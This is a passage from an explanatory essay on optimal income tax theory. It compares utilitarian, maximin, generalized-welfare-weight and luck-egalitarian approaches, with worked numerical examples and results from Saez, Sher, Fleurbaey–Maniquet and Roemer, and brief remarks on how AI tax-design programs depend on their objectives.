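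For years, many economists drew a different lesson from Mirrlees's model. If there is a highest income, the person who earns it should face a marginal rate of zero, since nobody earns more and a positive rate at that income would only discourage work. This result holds under any objective that gives that person a positive weight, but Saez found that it has no practical interest. In US wage data from 1992 and 1993, people who earned more than $30 million averaged about twice that amount, so there was still plenty of income to tax above that threshold.

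### Rates below the top

A simplified economy shows how inequality aversion affects the rest of the schedule. Suppose that all earnings, not only high ones, follow the Pareto distribution with a = 1.5, that the elasticity is 0.25 everywhere, and that the welfare weights come from applying the isoelastic formula to earnings before tax. Then G at any income is the share of people who earn more, raised to the power γ/1.5.

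| Inequality aversion γ | Best marginal rate at the 10th percentile | At the median | At the 90th percentile | At the 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 35% | 59% | 68% |
| 1 | 15% | 50% | 68% | 72% |
| 2 | 26% | 62% | 72% | 73% |
| Maximin | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |

Raising γ from 1 to 2 increases the best marginal tax rate by 12 percentage points at the median but by only one at the 99th percentile. At γ = 1, the planner already gives the highest earners almost no weight, so greater inequality aversion can reduce their weight only slightly. The people above a lower tax bracket include many with middling incomes, whose weight can still fall a lot.

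Actual incomes differ from this example mainly at the bottom. Few people earn very little and nearly everybody earns more than they do, so a is close to zero there. The best rates are therefore high at the bottom even when G is not much below one. Saez simulated the best schedules using US tax returns from 1992 and found a U shape in every case. Marginal rates fell until earnings of about $75,000, rose until about $200,000 and then leveled off.

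Somebody with no earnings receives a guaranteed income, which the government withdraws as earnings rise. This withdrawal is why rates are high at the bottom, even though poor people need not be net payers. The table gives Saez's results for the version of the model in which people do not work more to make up for lost income.

| Objective and elasticity | Average marginal rate, weighted by income | Top rate | Guaranteed income as a share of average income |
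|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian, 0.25 | 51% | 68% | 33% |
| Maximin, 0.25 | 68% | 68% | 55% |
| Utilitarian, 0.5 | 38% | 51% | 21% |
| Maximin, 0.5 | 52% | 51% | 42% |

With either elasticity, switching from the utilitarian objective to maximin leaves the top rate where it was and adds more than 20 percentage points to the guaranteed income. The extra money comes from higher marginal rates below the top, with the largest increases at low incomes. (Average income is itself lower under maximin, so the guaranteed income rises by less in dollars than the percentages suggest.)

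A utilitarian who assumes the lower elasticity would choose an average rate of 51 percent, and a follower of maximin who assumes the higher one would choose 52 percent. But the utilitarian would tax top earners at a rate 17 percentage points higher than the follower of maximin would.

Mirrlees's own simulations produced much lower rates, though he admitted he had expected the utilitarian analysis to yield "an argument for high tax rates". Stern's *On the Specification of Models of Optimum Income Taxation* gives the median person's marginal rate as 20 or 22 percent under the utilitarian objective, depending on how much revenue the government needed, and 33 percent under a more egalitarian one. Atkinson later tried maximin in the same model and got about 50 percent.

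Stern thought that a planner could reach such rates without maximin, because Mirrlees had assumed stronger responses to taxes than studies of working hours suggested. Saez later put the elasticities in Mirrlees's example at between about 0.5 and 1. With an elasticity of 0.25, Saez's utilitarian planner sets an average rate of 51 percent, close to Atkinson's maximin rate for the median person, although the two figures measure slightly different things. The spread of skills also matters. When Mirrlees assumed a far wider spread, which he considered unrealistic, the median rate under the more egalitarian objective rose to 56 percent, and about a quarter of the population did no work.

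Economists still disagree about the shape of the schedule. Dahan and Strawczynski (2000) replied to Diamond in *Optimal Income Taxation*, showing that rates that had risen at high incomes fell instead once the model assumed that people work more to make up for lost income. Saez still found rising rates under a similar assumption, using a distribution with more very high earners. Gruber and Saez, whose estimates of the elasticity are much higher for the rich, favor a large guaranteed income that the government withdraws quickly as income rises, followed by lower marginal rates at higher incomes, for most degrees of concern about inequality.

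In *Optimal Income Taxation*, Heathcote and Tsujiyama (2017) found that marginal rates rise with income all the way up in their main utilitarian case, rather than following a U shape. Their model assumes that families absorb some of the risk of low pay by sharing income, which leaves less for the government to do. They attribute the schedule's shape to how much revenue the government needs. Any planner who favors redistribution will take nearly as much as possible from the top. If that raises enough, rates on lower incomes can stay low. A planner who wants a larger guaranteed income has to raise rates on lower incomes too, so the schedule first flattens and then becomes U-shaped.

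Heathcote and Tsujiyama also tried an objective whose weight on redistribution they had matched to the existing US tax system. The possible gains from reform, which were sizable under the utilitarian objective, shrank to less than 0.1 percent of consumption, and switching to the best flat tax caused a loss of about 0.6 percent. An AI tax designer could therefore recommend sweeping reform or almost none from the same data, depending on its objective.

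### Why maximin does not equalize incomes

The worst-off people in these models are those with no earnings, who live on the guaranteed income, so under maximin everyone who earns anything has a welfare weight of zero. G is then zero in every bracket above the bottom, and the best rate is 1 / (1 + a × e). This rate also raises the most revenue, which the government wants in order to pay for the guaranteed income.

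The best tax rate stops rising at the point where higher rates would bring in less money. In Saez's flat-tax version with an elasticity of 0.25, the maximin rate is 80 percent and the guaranteed income is 55 percent of average income. A person who earns ten times the average keeps a fifth of those earnings and also gets the guaranteed income. That person ends up with 2.55 times average income, which is 4.6 times what someone with no earnings has. Raising the rate to 90 percent would narrow the gap, but the person with no earnings would get less.

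Diamond and Saez point out that a top rate above the revenue-maximizing one is Pareto inefficient, since lowering it would make top earners better off and leave more money for everyone else. A planner would exceed the revenue-maximizing rate only if G were negative, as it can be under the logarithmic objective described in the previous section. At G = −0.25, the best top rate is 77 percent rather than 73 percent.

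Some people think gains to the rich can be bad in themselves. Stern quotes the historian R. H. Tawney, who wanted to make the rich poorer as well as the poor richer, and called both extremes "degrading and anti-social".

Stern suggests that maximin appeals partly because it avoids most of the difficulty of measuring utility. The planner has to know who is worst off, but not how much an extra dollar adds to anyone's well-being. However, maximin also gives a cleaner on $15,000 as little weight as a banker on $15 million if somebody else is worse off than both.

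### What the model leaves out

The formula assumes that people adjust how much they earn in small steps. Diamond and Saez argue that low earners mostly decide whether to work at all, so they recommend subsidizing low earnings. Such a subsidy gives a low-paid worker more government money than a person without a job receives. A utilitarian may support this because low-paid workers have high welfare weights. But maximin gives those workers no weight, and each person the subsidy draws into work costs the government more than they did when they were out of work, which leaves less for people with no earnings.

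Mirrlees also assumed that a person's hourly pay does not depend on how much anyone else works. Stern found this worrying, because a shortage of one skill can make other skills less productive. If surgeons respond to a tax by working less, for example, nurses may lose work too. Two planners who would agree on the top rate under Mirrlees's assumption might then disagree. One who gives low-paid workers a high weight might want a lower rate than one who cares only about people without earnings, who lose only if revenue falls. Similarly, in the AI Economist, a higher rate in the second-highest bracket cut the incomes of the least skilled workers.

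Migration probably changes the comparison less. When a high earner moves abroad, the government loses all the tax that person paid, not just the tax on a few marginal dollars, so the threat of migration acts much like a higher elasticity at the top. In Saez's simulations, doubling the elasticity at every income cut the guaranteed income by 12 or 13 percent of average income under both objectives, so the gap between the two guaranteed incomes stayed almost the same. Mirrlees disliked having to ignore migration, which he thought had a major influence on actual tax systems.

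The model also leaves out time, so it ignores saving and the years that people spend acquiring skills. Short-run data can overstate how much people respond to taxes. Diamond and Saez describe how Americans rushed to realize capital gains in 1986 and to exercise stock options in 1992, both times ahead of a tax increase. People who move income from one year to another look very responsive in a single year's data, but the government loses much less revenue over time. A high tax might also discourage long training, and short-run data would miss that effect because it could take decades to appear. Either error leads a planner to use the wrong elasticity column in the top-rate table. The choice of column barely changes the gaps between planners who give top earners a weight of 0.5 or less, but at higher weights the gaps shrink as the elasticity rises.

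Bargaining over pay could narrow the gap between the top tax rates that different objectives recommend. The basic formula assumes that people are paid what they add to production, but some executives may raise their pay at the expense of colleagues or shareholders. Thomas Piketty, Saez and Stantcheva separated this bargaining response to taxes from other responses, and Equitable Growth's *Determining the optimal U.S. tax rate for higher earners* reports that their best top rate was 83 percent, compared with 57 percent when they used a single elasticity. An executive who bargains slightly less hard because of a tax loses almost nothing, since the last bit of effort was barely worthwhile, and someone else gets the money. Even a planner who gave everyone the same welfare weight would therefore have a reason to tax top earners, although the basic formula gives a rate of zero in that case.

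## Can principles of fairness be written directly as weights?

The tax formulas in the previous section use welfare weights, but not the social welfare function behind them. Saez and Stantcheva (2016) propose setting the weights directly from a principle of fairness, without the function, and call the results generalized welfare weights. For example, a libertarian could give more weight to people who pay more tax, and someone who cares about equality of opportunity could give more weight to people from poor families.

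They judge a small reform that leaves the government's budget unchanged by multiplying each person's gain or loss in dollars by that person's weight and adding up the results. If the total is positive, the reform is worth making. Suppose a reform takes $10 from Ann, who pays $20,000 in tax, and gives it to Bob, who pays $5,000. A libertarian who gives Ann a weight of 1.2 and Bob a weight of 0.8 counts a loss of 12 against a gain of 8 and rejects the reform. A tax system is locally optimal when no small reform passes this test.

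A weight can depend on facts that don't affect a person's utility, such as what their parents earned, and ignore facts that do, such as a taste for leisure. A tax schedule based on income requires only the average weight at each income, so the tax office doesn't have to observe these facts about individuals.

### How each principle enters the tax formula

The formula for the best marginal rate is still T′ = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e), where G is the average weight of everyone who earns more than z. Each principle leads to a different G.

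| Principle | Weight, before rescaling to average one | Effect on G |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Falls as after-tax income rises | Falls toward zero at high incomes |
| Libertarian | Rises with tax paid | Stays at one, so the best marginal rate is zero |
| Mixed | Falls with after-tax income, rises with tax paid | Depends on the balance between the two |
| Poverty | One below the poverty line, zero above it | Zero at every income above the line |
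| Equality of opportunity | One for people from disadvantaged families, zero for others | Disadvantaged people's share of those earning more than z, divided by their share of the population |

The libertarian result, that everyone pays the same amount of tax, follows from the formula. If marginal rates were positive, high earners would pay more tax than other people and have above-average weights. G would then be above one, and the formula would imply negative rates. Negative rates would likewise imply positive ones, so marginal rates must be zero.

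For equality of opportunity, Saez and Stantcheva used data on Americans born in 1980 and 1981. They counted people as disadvantaged if their parents were in the bottom half of the income distribution. This group made up half of the population but only 17 percent of people above the 99th percentile, which gives a G of 0.34. The rates below assume an elasticity of 0.5.

| Income percentile | Share of higher earners from disadvantaged families | G | Best marginal rate, equality of opportunity | Best marginal rate, utilitarian with logarithmic utility |
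|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25th | 44% | 0.89 | 53% | 67% |
| 50th | 37% | 0.75 | 45% | 58% |
| 75th | 30% | 0.61 | 40% | 51% |
| 90th | 24% | 0.47 | 34% | 42% |
| 99th | 17% | 0.34 | 46% | 54% |
| 99.9th | 17% | 0.33 | 47% | 56% |

The equality-of-opportunity rates are 8 to 14 points lower because some high earners grew up in poorer families. The rates would be higher in a country where fewer people from poorer families became high earners. This argument for redistribution does not depend on the marginal utility of money.

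### The puzzles that the weights were meant to solve

When earnings don't respond to taxes, utilitarianism recommends no tax if the marginal utility of money is constant, but full equality of incomes if it diminishes even slightly. Saez and Stantcheva find this jump odd. They also think that many people would object to full equality even if nobody worked any less.

Mixed weights give less extreme answers. Suppose a person's weight depends on after-tax income minus α times the tax paid, and falls as that amount rises. With fixed earnings, the planner moves money until everyone has the same weight, which requires a flat tax rate of 1/(1 + α). If α is 1 and two people earn $20,000 and $100,000, the rate is 50 percent and the richer person pays the poorer one $20,000. The richer person then has $80,000 and the poorer one $40,000. Subtracting the tax from the first amount and adding the transfer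 to the second gives $60,000 for both, so their weights are equal.

Another puzzle is how to weight people who could work but choose to live on transfers, whom Saez and Stantcheva call "free loaders". A utilitarian gives the same weight to all non-workers with the same income and utility function. Generalized weights can instead depend on whether someone would have worked without the transfers. If 30 percent of people don't work, and 20 percent wouldn't work even without transfers, giving the other 10 percent no weight cuts the average weight of non-workers by a third. The best tax rate then falls, and if non-workers' average weight drops below one, the government should subsidize low earnings.

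Standard theory also implies that taxes should depend on traits that predict earnings, such as height, which most people find unfair. Saez and Stantcheva suggest giving weight only to the group that a reform would tax more heavily. Lower taxes for one group are then acceptable only if they also help the other group. Suppose a uniform rate of 40 percent would pay for the government's needs, but revenue from short people peaks at a rate of 33 percent. Cutting their rate to 33 percent would raise more money, so the government could cut tall people's rate too.

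A government that tries directly to minimize the total shortfall of incomes below the poverty line may subsidize extra work by the poorest workers so heavily that they would be better off working less. Poverty weights avoid this subsidy. The planner still cares only about people below the line, but counts how a reform affects their well-being, including the effort of working.

### Weights that go round in a circle

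Sher (2024), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies*, proved that many of these weights give inconsistent rankings of tax policies. The proof assumes that when one tax system gradually changes into another, the last system is better than the first if every small step is an improvement, and equally good if no step makes any difference.

A 2021 draft by Sher illustrates the problem with libertarian weights. Three groups of equal size live in the East, the Interior and the West, and nobody can move. Everyone's utility is after-tax income minus an effort cost of z²/200, where z is earnings. (I have multiplied Sher's figures by 100.) A person with a marginal rate of zero earns 100, at an effort cost of 50, and a person with a marginal rate of 100 percent earns nothing. The government can set a separate marginal rate and fixed charge for each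 region.

In system A, people in the East pay a fixed charge of 50, people in the Interior face a marginal rate of 100 percent and no fixed charge, and people in the West pay a fixed charge of 25. System B swaps the taxes of the East and the Interior. Systems A′ and B′ are the same as A and B, except that each person in the East pays $1 more and each person in the West pays $1 less.

| System | Tax paid in East, Interior, West | Utility in East, Interior, West |
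|---|---|---|
| A | 50, 0, 25 | 0, 0, 25 |
| A′ | 51, 0, 24 | −1, 0, 26 |
| B | 0, 50, 25 | 0, 0, 25 |
| B′ | 1, 50, 24 | −1, 0, 26 |

All four systems raise the same revenue. The libertarian weights rank them as follows:

1. A is better than A′. People in the East pay more tax than people in the West, so they have higher weights, and taking a dollar from them to give to the West makes things worse.
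2. B′ is better than B. Here people in the East pay less than people in the West, so the same transfer is an improvement.
3. A and B are equally good. The government can get from A to B by gradually raising the East's marginal rate and cutting its fixed charge so that utility there stays at zero, while doing the reverse in the Interior. At one point on the way, for example, the marginal rates are 60 and 80 percent and the taxes paid are 32 and 18. Revenue never changes and nobody gains or loses at any step, so the weighted total is zero whatever the weights are.
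4. A′ and B′ are equally good for the same reason.

So the ranking is circular, with A better than A′, A′ as good as B′, B′ better than B, and B as good as A. Utilitarian weights avoid this. People in the East have the same utility in A as in B, so they have the same weight in both, and moving a dollar to the West is either right in both or wrong in both.

### Which weights are consistent

Sher's theorem generalizes this example. Sher calls weights "structurally utilitarian" if a person's weight can change only when that person's utility changes, though two people with the same utility can have different weights. When this condition holds, the weights come from an ordinary social welfare function that applies an increasing function to each person's utility, possibly a different one for each person, and adds up the results. When it fails, there are always four tax systems that raise equal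 revenue and form a circle like the one above.

Sher also constructs circles with taxes that depend only on income, so the taxes don't have to differ by region. Like Saez and Stantcheva's theory, the proof assumes that people never work more to make up for income lost to a tax. Sher expects a similar result without this assumption.

Libertarian weights fail the condition because a person can pay more tax without being worse off, as in the East. Poverty weights also fail it, because a person can rise above the poverty line by working more and be no better off after accounting for the extra effort.

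The equality-of-opportunity weights, at least in the form that Saez and Stantcheva apply to the US data, correspond to a social welfare function that counts only people from disadvantaged families. This is possible because nobody's family background changes with the tax schedule.

Libertarian weights also pass if earnings never respond to taxes, because paying more tax then always makes a person worse off. The mixed weights in the example with fixed earnings pass too. Saez and Stantcheva's answer to the puzzle of full redistribution is therefore consistent, but they could have reached it with an ordinary social welfare function.

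### Fairness against the Pareto principle

One way to break the circle is to say that B′ is better than A′ because the taxes fall differently, even though everyone is equally well off in both. Generalized weights can't express this, since they only add up gains and losses, and nobody gains or loses on the way from A′ to B′.

Sher therefore suggests a social welfare function with a separate term for the wrong done by taxing people. In one purely libertarian version, the wrong grows with the square of the tax. The squares add up to 3,125 each for A and B, 3,177 for A′, and 3,077 for B′. B′ is best, A and B tie, and A′ is worst, so the ranking doesn't go in a circle.

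But suppose a windfall let the government give everyone ten cents under A′ without changing their taxes. Everyone would now prefer A′ to B′, but the function would still rank B′ higher. This violates the Pareto principle, which requires that a policy rank higher if everyone prefers it.

Kaplow and Shavell (2001), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, show that the problem is general. If a ranking depends on anything besides utilities, it must sometimes place one situation above another even though everyone is equally well off in both. If a little of some good that everyone wants is added to the lower-ranked situation, everyone will prefer that situation. But as long as the ranking is continuous, meaning that tiny changes in the good have only tiny effects on the score, a small enough addition won't reverse the order, so the ranking will still favour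 the situation that everyone likes less.

This argument does not require continuity, the assumption that might look like its weak point. *Kaplow–Shavell welfarism without continuity* (Woo, 2018) replaces continuity with a weaker condition that keeps small errors from being magnified in the evaluation.

The economists Marc Fleurbaey, Bertil Tungodden and Howard Chang objected that the theorem leaves more room for fairness than its title suggests. Each society could rank policies by utilities alone, but different societies could use different rules for reasons of fairness. In a 2004 reply, Kaplow and Shavell agreed but called the point irrelevant. Someone who thinks that punishments should fit crimes, for example, wants that fit to matter within a single society, even when comparing two legal systems that leave everyone equally well off.

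Kaplow and Shavell conclude that policy assessment should leave such principles out. In the 2021 draft, Sher argues instead for reconsidering the Pareto principle, because people who take rights seriously should sometimes accept lower well-being to protect them. In the published abstract, Sher no longer mentions Pareto and calls for "a more thoroughgoing modification of the utilitarian approach". I find Sher's argument harder to accept for libertarian rights than for some other values, because if every taxpayer would rather have A′ with the ten cents, it is hard to say whose rights B′ protects.

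Fleurbaey and François Maniquet take a middle position, keeping the Pareto principle and using fairness to decide how to measure and compare people's well-being. A planner could, for instance, count a disability as making someone worse off but ignore a dislike of work. This approach gives consistent rankings, though Sher doubts it can capture everything people mean by rights, merit or fair procedure.

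### Are the weights needed only at the current tax system?

A defender of generalized weights could say that a government has to judge a proposed reform to its existing tax system, never to compare four hypothetical systems, so it needs weights only for the people who live under the existing system now. Saez and Stantcheva describe their theory as local and say that it can't rank two local optima, though they expect most applications to have only one.

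Sher replies that if the current system isn't optimal, the government will want to find one that is, which means judging other systems too. The theory is also supposed to explain why one person deserves more weight than another. A theory that explains this assigns weights under every system, and we can check whether those weights are consistent. Comparing only systems close to the current one doesn't avoid the problem either, because Sher can construct circular rankings within an arbitrarily small range of tax systems.

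The defence seems adequate for a legislature voting once on a small change, but it is much weaker for a planner who makes many changes in a row. The planner could get a consistent ranking by freezing the weights at their current values. But with weights frozen at system A, a dollar for someone in the East would always count for more than a dollar for someone in the West, however much money had already moved east. The planner would eventually have to update the weights, and the ranking could then go in circles again.

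Saez and Stantcheva also show that, at any local optimum, some ordinary weighted sum of utilities satisfies the same tax formula. But nobody can write this sum down in advance, because its weights depend on the solution.

### What a hill-climbing program would do

Many optimization programs work like a walker in fog who feels which way the ground slopes and steps uphill. Sher compares welfare weights to these slopes. Anyone who knows a hill's slope at every point can work out its shape, but weights that form a circle don't match the slopes of any hill. Sher doesn't discuss learning systems, so the consequences below are my inference from the example.

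A program that accepts any change with a positive weighted total could cycle forever, recording an improvement at every step. Suppose it starts at A and moves toward B in small steps. While people in the East pay more tax than people in the West, it adds a small transfer from West to East to each step, which counts as an improvement under the libertarian weights. Once people in the East pay less, it sends the money back, which also counts as an improvement. The program can return from B to A in the same way and end up where it began.

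A program that always chose the most valuable change might still eventually stop making changes. In this example, no small reform improves on a system with no marginal rates and a charge of $25 per person.

If the program could adjust only the fixed charges, it would equalize taxes at 25 each, and the result would depend on where it started. Starting from A, people in the East would end up with a utility of 25 and people in the Interior with −25. Starting from B, these utilities would be reversed, even though everyone is equally well off in A and B. A utilitarian program with diminishing marginal utility would give everyone the same utility from either starting point.

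Reinforcement learners such as the AI Economist's planner need a numerical score, and inconsistent weights can't be turned into one. A programmer might try to create a score by multiplying each person's utility by their current weight and maximizing the total. Saez and Stantcheva warn that such a score can favour a reform that raises the weights even though it makes everyone slightly worse off. The LLM Economist's score has this flaw, as the earlier example with identical workers showed.

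## Should taxes compensate for bad luck but not for choices?

A woman who works full time for a low wage and a man who works two days a week for a high one may both earn $20,000 a year. A utilitarian tax designer would ask how much an extra dollar adds to each person's well-being and ignore why they earn so little. In the 1980s, the philosophers Ronald Dworkin, Richard Arneson and G. A. Cohen argued instead that society should compensate people for bad circumstances, such as a poor family, little talent or a disability, but not for the results of their own choices, such as how much to work. *Equality of Opportunity* (Roemer and Trannoy, 2014) credits the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson with a common name for this view, "luck egalitarianism".

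The view that taxes should compensate for bad luck but not for choices combines two principles, compensation and neutrality. Compensation requires that people with the same tastes end up equally well off, whatever their wages. Neutrality requires that people with the same wage receive the same transfer or pay the same tax, whatever their tastes. Fleurbaey and Maniquet (2018) explain in *Optimal Income Taxation Theory and Principles of Fairness* that a government can't generally satisfy both, even if it knows everyone's wage and tastes.

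Suppose that Dan and Fay like to work 40 hours a week, whatever the pay, and that Eve and Gus like to work 10. Dan and Eve can earn $10 an hour, and Fay and Gus can earn $30. Each week, Dan earns $400, Eve $100, Fay $1,200 and Gus $300.

Dan and Fay have the same tastes, so compensation requires closing the $800 gap between their incomes. It also requires closing the $200 gap between Eve and Gus. Under neutrality, Dan and Eve receive the same transfer, and Fay and Gus pay the same tax. Closing both gaps is therefore impossible, because the transfer and the tax would have to add up to both $800 and $200.

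The conflict disappears if everyone has the same tastes, because the government can then equalize well-being, or if everyone has the same wage, because it can then leave incomes alone. Maximizing a sum of utilities, even a weighted sum, doesn't lead to both policies unless the weights depend on the whole population in a complicated way.

### Comparing people at a reference wage

Fleurbaey and Maniquet look for a ranking of policies that gives the right answer in both of these simple cases and a reasonable compromise in other cases. They use only each person's own ranking of combinations of work and income, and don't compare how strongly people feel.

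One of their rankings starts from a reference wage. For each person, it asks what lump sum, together with the freedom to work any number of hours at the reference wage, would leave that person exactly as satisfied as now. In symbols, a person's score is

m = the smallest t for which some number of hours h, with an income of t + (reference wage × h), is at least as good as the person's actual hours and income

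The person with the lowest m is the worst off, and the best policy makes the lowest m as high as possible. If the reference wage is $10 and Fay has $650 left after tax, her m is $250, because $250 plus 40 hours at $10 would also give her $650.

The table shows the weekly incomes that this method recommends if the government can set a separate tax or transfer for each person.

| Person | Wage and hours | Earnings | Income, reference wage $10 | Income, reference wage $30 | Income, own wage as reference |
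|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | $10, 40 hours | $400 | $650 | $950 | $400 |
| Eve | $10, 10 hours | $100 | $350 | $50 | $100 |
| Fay | $30, 40 hours | $1,200 | $650 | $950 | $1,200 |
| Gus | $30, 10 hours | $300 | $350 | $50 | $300 |

With either common reference wage, people with the same tastes have the same income, so the ranking fully meets the demand for compensation, but it meets the demand for neutrality only for people whose actual wage equals the reference wage. At a reference wage of $10, Dan and Eve each receive $250, but Fay pays $550 while Gus receives $50. A low reference wage favours people who prefer to work less, and a high one favours people who like to work.

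The last column uses each person's own wage as the reference, so m is the transfer that the person receives. Making these transfers equal means no redistribution, which is the libertarian answer. All three columns follow maximin, so the measure of well-being can matter more than the degree of inequality aversion.

A person's m rises whenever they become better off in their own judgment, so these rankings respect the Pareto principle. Each policy also gets a single score, which rules out the circular rankings that Sher found with libertarian weights. Fleurbaey and Maniquet use maximin because, with so little information about people, even mild requirements of equality lead to absolute priority for the worst off. A designer who finds this too extreme can apply a less egalitarian formula to the same values of m.

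### Why the marginal rate is zero on low earnings

A real government bases its taxes on earnings alone. Suppose the reference wage is the lowest wage, and a household working full time at this wage earns $25,000 a year, the figure Fleurbaey and Maniquet use for the United States. Households on this wage earn anything from zero to $25,000, depending on their tastes.

Suppose a household with no earnings receives $12,000, and the transfer falls steadily to $6,000 for a household earning $25,000. Full-time workers on the lowest wage then have an m of $6,000, the lowest in the population. If the government cuts every larger transfer in this range to $6,000, nobody's m falls below $6,000, and the government has money left over. Sharing that money among everyone raises the lowest m. The best schedule therefore pays the same transfer at every income up to $25,000, which makes the marginal rate zero.

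Households with higher earnings have a welfare weight of zero, so they face the revenue-maximizing rate, 1 / (1 + a × e), as they would under ordinary maximin. The reference-wage ranking treats the working poor differently. A full-time worker on the lowest wage keeps the whole transfer and all their pay, but people with no earnings may receive less than under ordinary maximin.

Fleurbaey and Maniquet also simulated the best taxes for a population like that of the United States, using full-time reference wages of zero, $25,000 and $50,000 a year. Marginal rates on income above $25,000 were the same in all three cases, so the choice of reference wage affected only how the tax schedule treated poorer households relative to one another.

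An analysis of the 2013 US tax and benefit rules for a couple with two children found that households with no earnings and those earning $25,000 tied for worst off when the reference wage was 76 percent of the lowest wage. This implies that going from no earnings to $25,000 raised a household's net income by only $19,000. If the reference wage is instead the lowest wage, the family earning $25,000 from full-time work is worse off than the family with no earnings, so the tax system should raise the working family's income first.

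Fleurbaey and Maniquet (2006), in *Fair Income Tax*, go further with another ranking, under which the greatest subsidies go to people with the lowest skill who work the longest hours. Marginal rates on low incomes are then zero or negative on average. To compare two tax schedules, they find the highest average tax rate that each imposes on low incomes and choose the schedule where it is lower.

These results look more like actual policy and differ sharply from Saez's simulations, in which low earners faced high marginal rates. In *Preference Responsibility versus Poverty Reduction in the Taxation of Labor Incomes*, Henry de Frahan and Maniquet (2021) combined neutrality with a concern for poverty and again found zero and negative rates on low incomes. When they calibrated their formula to the US economy, it roughly matched the existing tax schedule for households with children.

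### Roemer's equality of opportunity

The economist John Roemer sorts people into types who share a chosen list of circumstances, such as parents' education. Within each type, he treats a person's rank in the income distribution as a measure of effort. Someone at the 70th percentile among the children of unskilled workers counts as having made the same effort as someone at the 70th percentile among the children of professionals. Roemer uses ranks because circumstances affect effort too. If children of professionals typically study more, he doesn't want to give them credit for it.

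At each rank, Roemer's objective counts only the income of the type that does worst there. It then averages these incomes over all ranks. If one type is behind at every rank, the objective is that type's average income after taxes and transfers. The objective is indifferent to inequality between people with the same circumstances, whereas neutrality opposes redistribution between them.

Roemer, Aaberge and colleagues (2003), in *To what extent do fiscal regimes equalize opportunities for income acquisition*, applied the method to surveys from 11 countries, mostly of men aged 25 to 40 who headed households. They considered only taxes with a single marginal rate and the same fixed payment or charge for everyone. In their main calculation, they sorted the men into three types by parents' education and assumed an elasticity of 0.06. For four countries, they also split each type by whether the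 men had scored above or below average on an intelligence test in their youth.

| Country | Pretax income of the least advantaged type, relative to the most advantaged | Actual marginal rate | Best rate, parents' education only | Best rate, with test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 69% | 24% | 65% | 72% |
| Netherlands | 83% | 53% | 47% | 70% |
| Sweden | 88% | 52% | 0% | 26% |
| Denmark | 83% | 44% | 0% | 0% |

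*The second column uses the three types based on parents' education.*

In the United States, the equal payment would rise from about $2,000 to $13,600 a year, and total pretax income would fall by 4.5 percent. In Sweden and Denmark, men with the least educated parents earned about 97 percent of the national average. An income tax would reduce their earnings by more than it gave them in transfers, so the best policy charges everyone the same amount of tax.

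The US rate depends heavily on the elasticity. At 0.03, it is about 82 percent. Roemer and colleagues' formula amounts to

best rate = 1 − e / [(1 + e)(1 − ḡ)], or zero if this is negative

where ḡ is the worst-off type's average pretax income divided by the national average, about 0.83 in the US data. With an elasticity of 0.25, the formula gives a rate of zero. This happens because the objective is income, so it counts the earnings that disadvantaged men give up when they work less but not the free time they gain. If it counted both, the flat-tax formula from the first section would apply, and the rate would be about 40 percent. Roemer and colleagues expected that using well-being instead of income would change little. At their own elasticity this is roughly right, since it raises the US rate by less than ten percentage points.

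### Where does luck end?

Adding one test score to the list of circumstances raised the best tax rate by 23 points in the Netherlands and 26 in Sweden. Roemer (2023), in *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity*, lets the researcher decide which circumstances are important. This makes the method adaptable, but it also lets a designer change the recommended tax a great deal without mentioning a welfare weight.

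Philosophers also disagree about the list. Suppose a woman's upbringing in a poor family left her with no wish to go to university. Dworkin would hold her responsible for this preference if she identifies with it. Roemer would not, because people may adopt modest ambitions to make a hard life bearable. Fleurbaey and Maniquet's approach is closer to Dworkin's. They could instead judge her situation by the preferences she would have had with a better start in life, but they would then have to override her actual preferences and give up the Pareto principle.

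Any list will also be incomplete. Roemer and colleagues attribute all remaining income differences to effort, including those due to plain luck. They acknowledge that their taxes therefore probably compensate disadvantaged people too little.

### Why incomes can't separate talent from taste

Suppose one worker earns $10 an hour and another $20, but two hours of work tire the first only as much as one hour tires the second. Earning $20 is then equally tiring for both, so they will choose the same income under every tax schedule. Nobody could tell them apart from their tax records, including an AI tax designer that tried thousands of schedules and recorded how incomes changed.

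Yet Fleurbaey and Maniquet rank the two workers differently. The first worker finds work easier, so she would gain more from the chance to work at any given reference wage. Given that chance, she would need a smaller lump sum to be as well off as she is now, so she counts as worse off.

To apply such a ranking in full, a designer needs data on hours or hourly wages as well as incomes, and has to estimate how tastes vary among people with the same wage. It also needs to know the reasons for those tastes. Some people work less because they are ill, care for children or relatives, or can get only dangerous or unpleasant jobs. Fleurbaey and Maniquet suggest a low reference wage as a partial remedy, since it is more generous to people who work little. A full remedy would require adding these disadvantages to the model and estimating how common they are. Roemer's method requires surveys that link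 people's incomes to their family backgrounds.

The designer needs these facts only about the population as a whole, not about each taxpayer. If the lowest wage is the reference, the designer can compare two tax schedules knowing only that wage and assuming that people who earn it are found at every income up to full-time pay. But even an hourly wage is an imperfect measure of circumstances, because it partly reflects earlier choices, such as whether to train for a skilled job. Fleurbaey and Maniquet's basic model treats the whole wage as a circumstance, while Roemer counts acquiring skills as a form of effort.

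### Is it too harsh on people who choose badly?

In the four-person example with a reference wage of $30, Eve pays $50 in tax out of her $100 to help support Dan, who earns four times as much. Roemer's objective can be harsh in a different way. If one type is behind at every rank, an extra dollar for the richest member of that type counts as much as an extra dollar for the poorest. The objective gives no weight to a poor man with well-educated parents, and neither do the equality-of-opportunity weights in the previous section.

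In practice, an income tax protects many people who have chosen badly, because income doesn't show whether someone chose badly or was unlucky. The US policy that Roemer and colleagues found best would pay $13,600 to every man in the population they studied, whether or not his own choices had made him poor. Fleurbaey and Maniquet also point out that using the lowest wage as the reference guarantees that nobody would be better off with no work and no income. No higher reference wage within the range of actual wages guarantees this.

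A designer can also relax the objective itself. *Accounting for Family Background when Designing Optimal Income Taxes* (Aaberge and Colombino) extends Roemer's criterion to count income differences within types as well as between them, and applies it to Italy. This departs from Roemer's original idea by giving some weight to inequalities that he attributes to effort. Someone who thinks nobody should be destitute, whatever the cause, has reason to accept that departure or to set a minimum income separately.

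## What if the goal is less poverty, enough for everyone, or wider capabilities?

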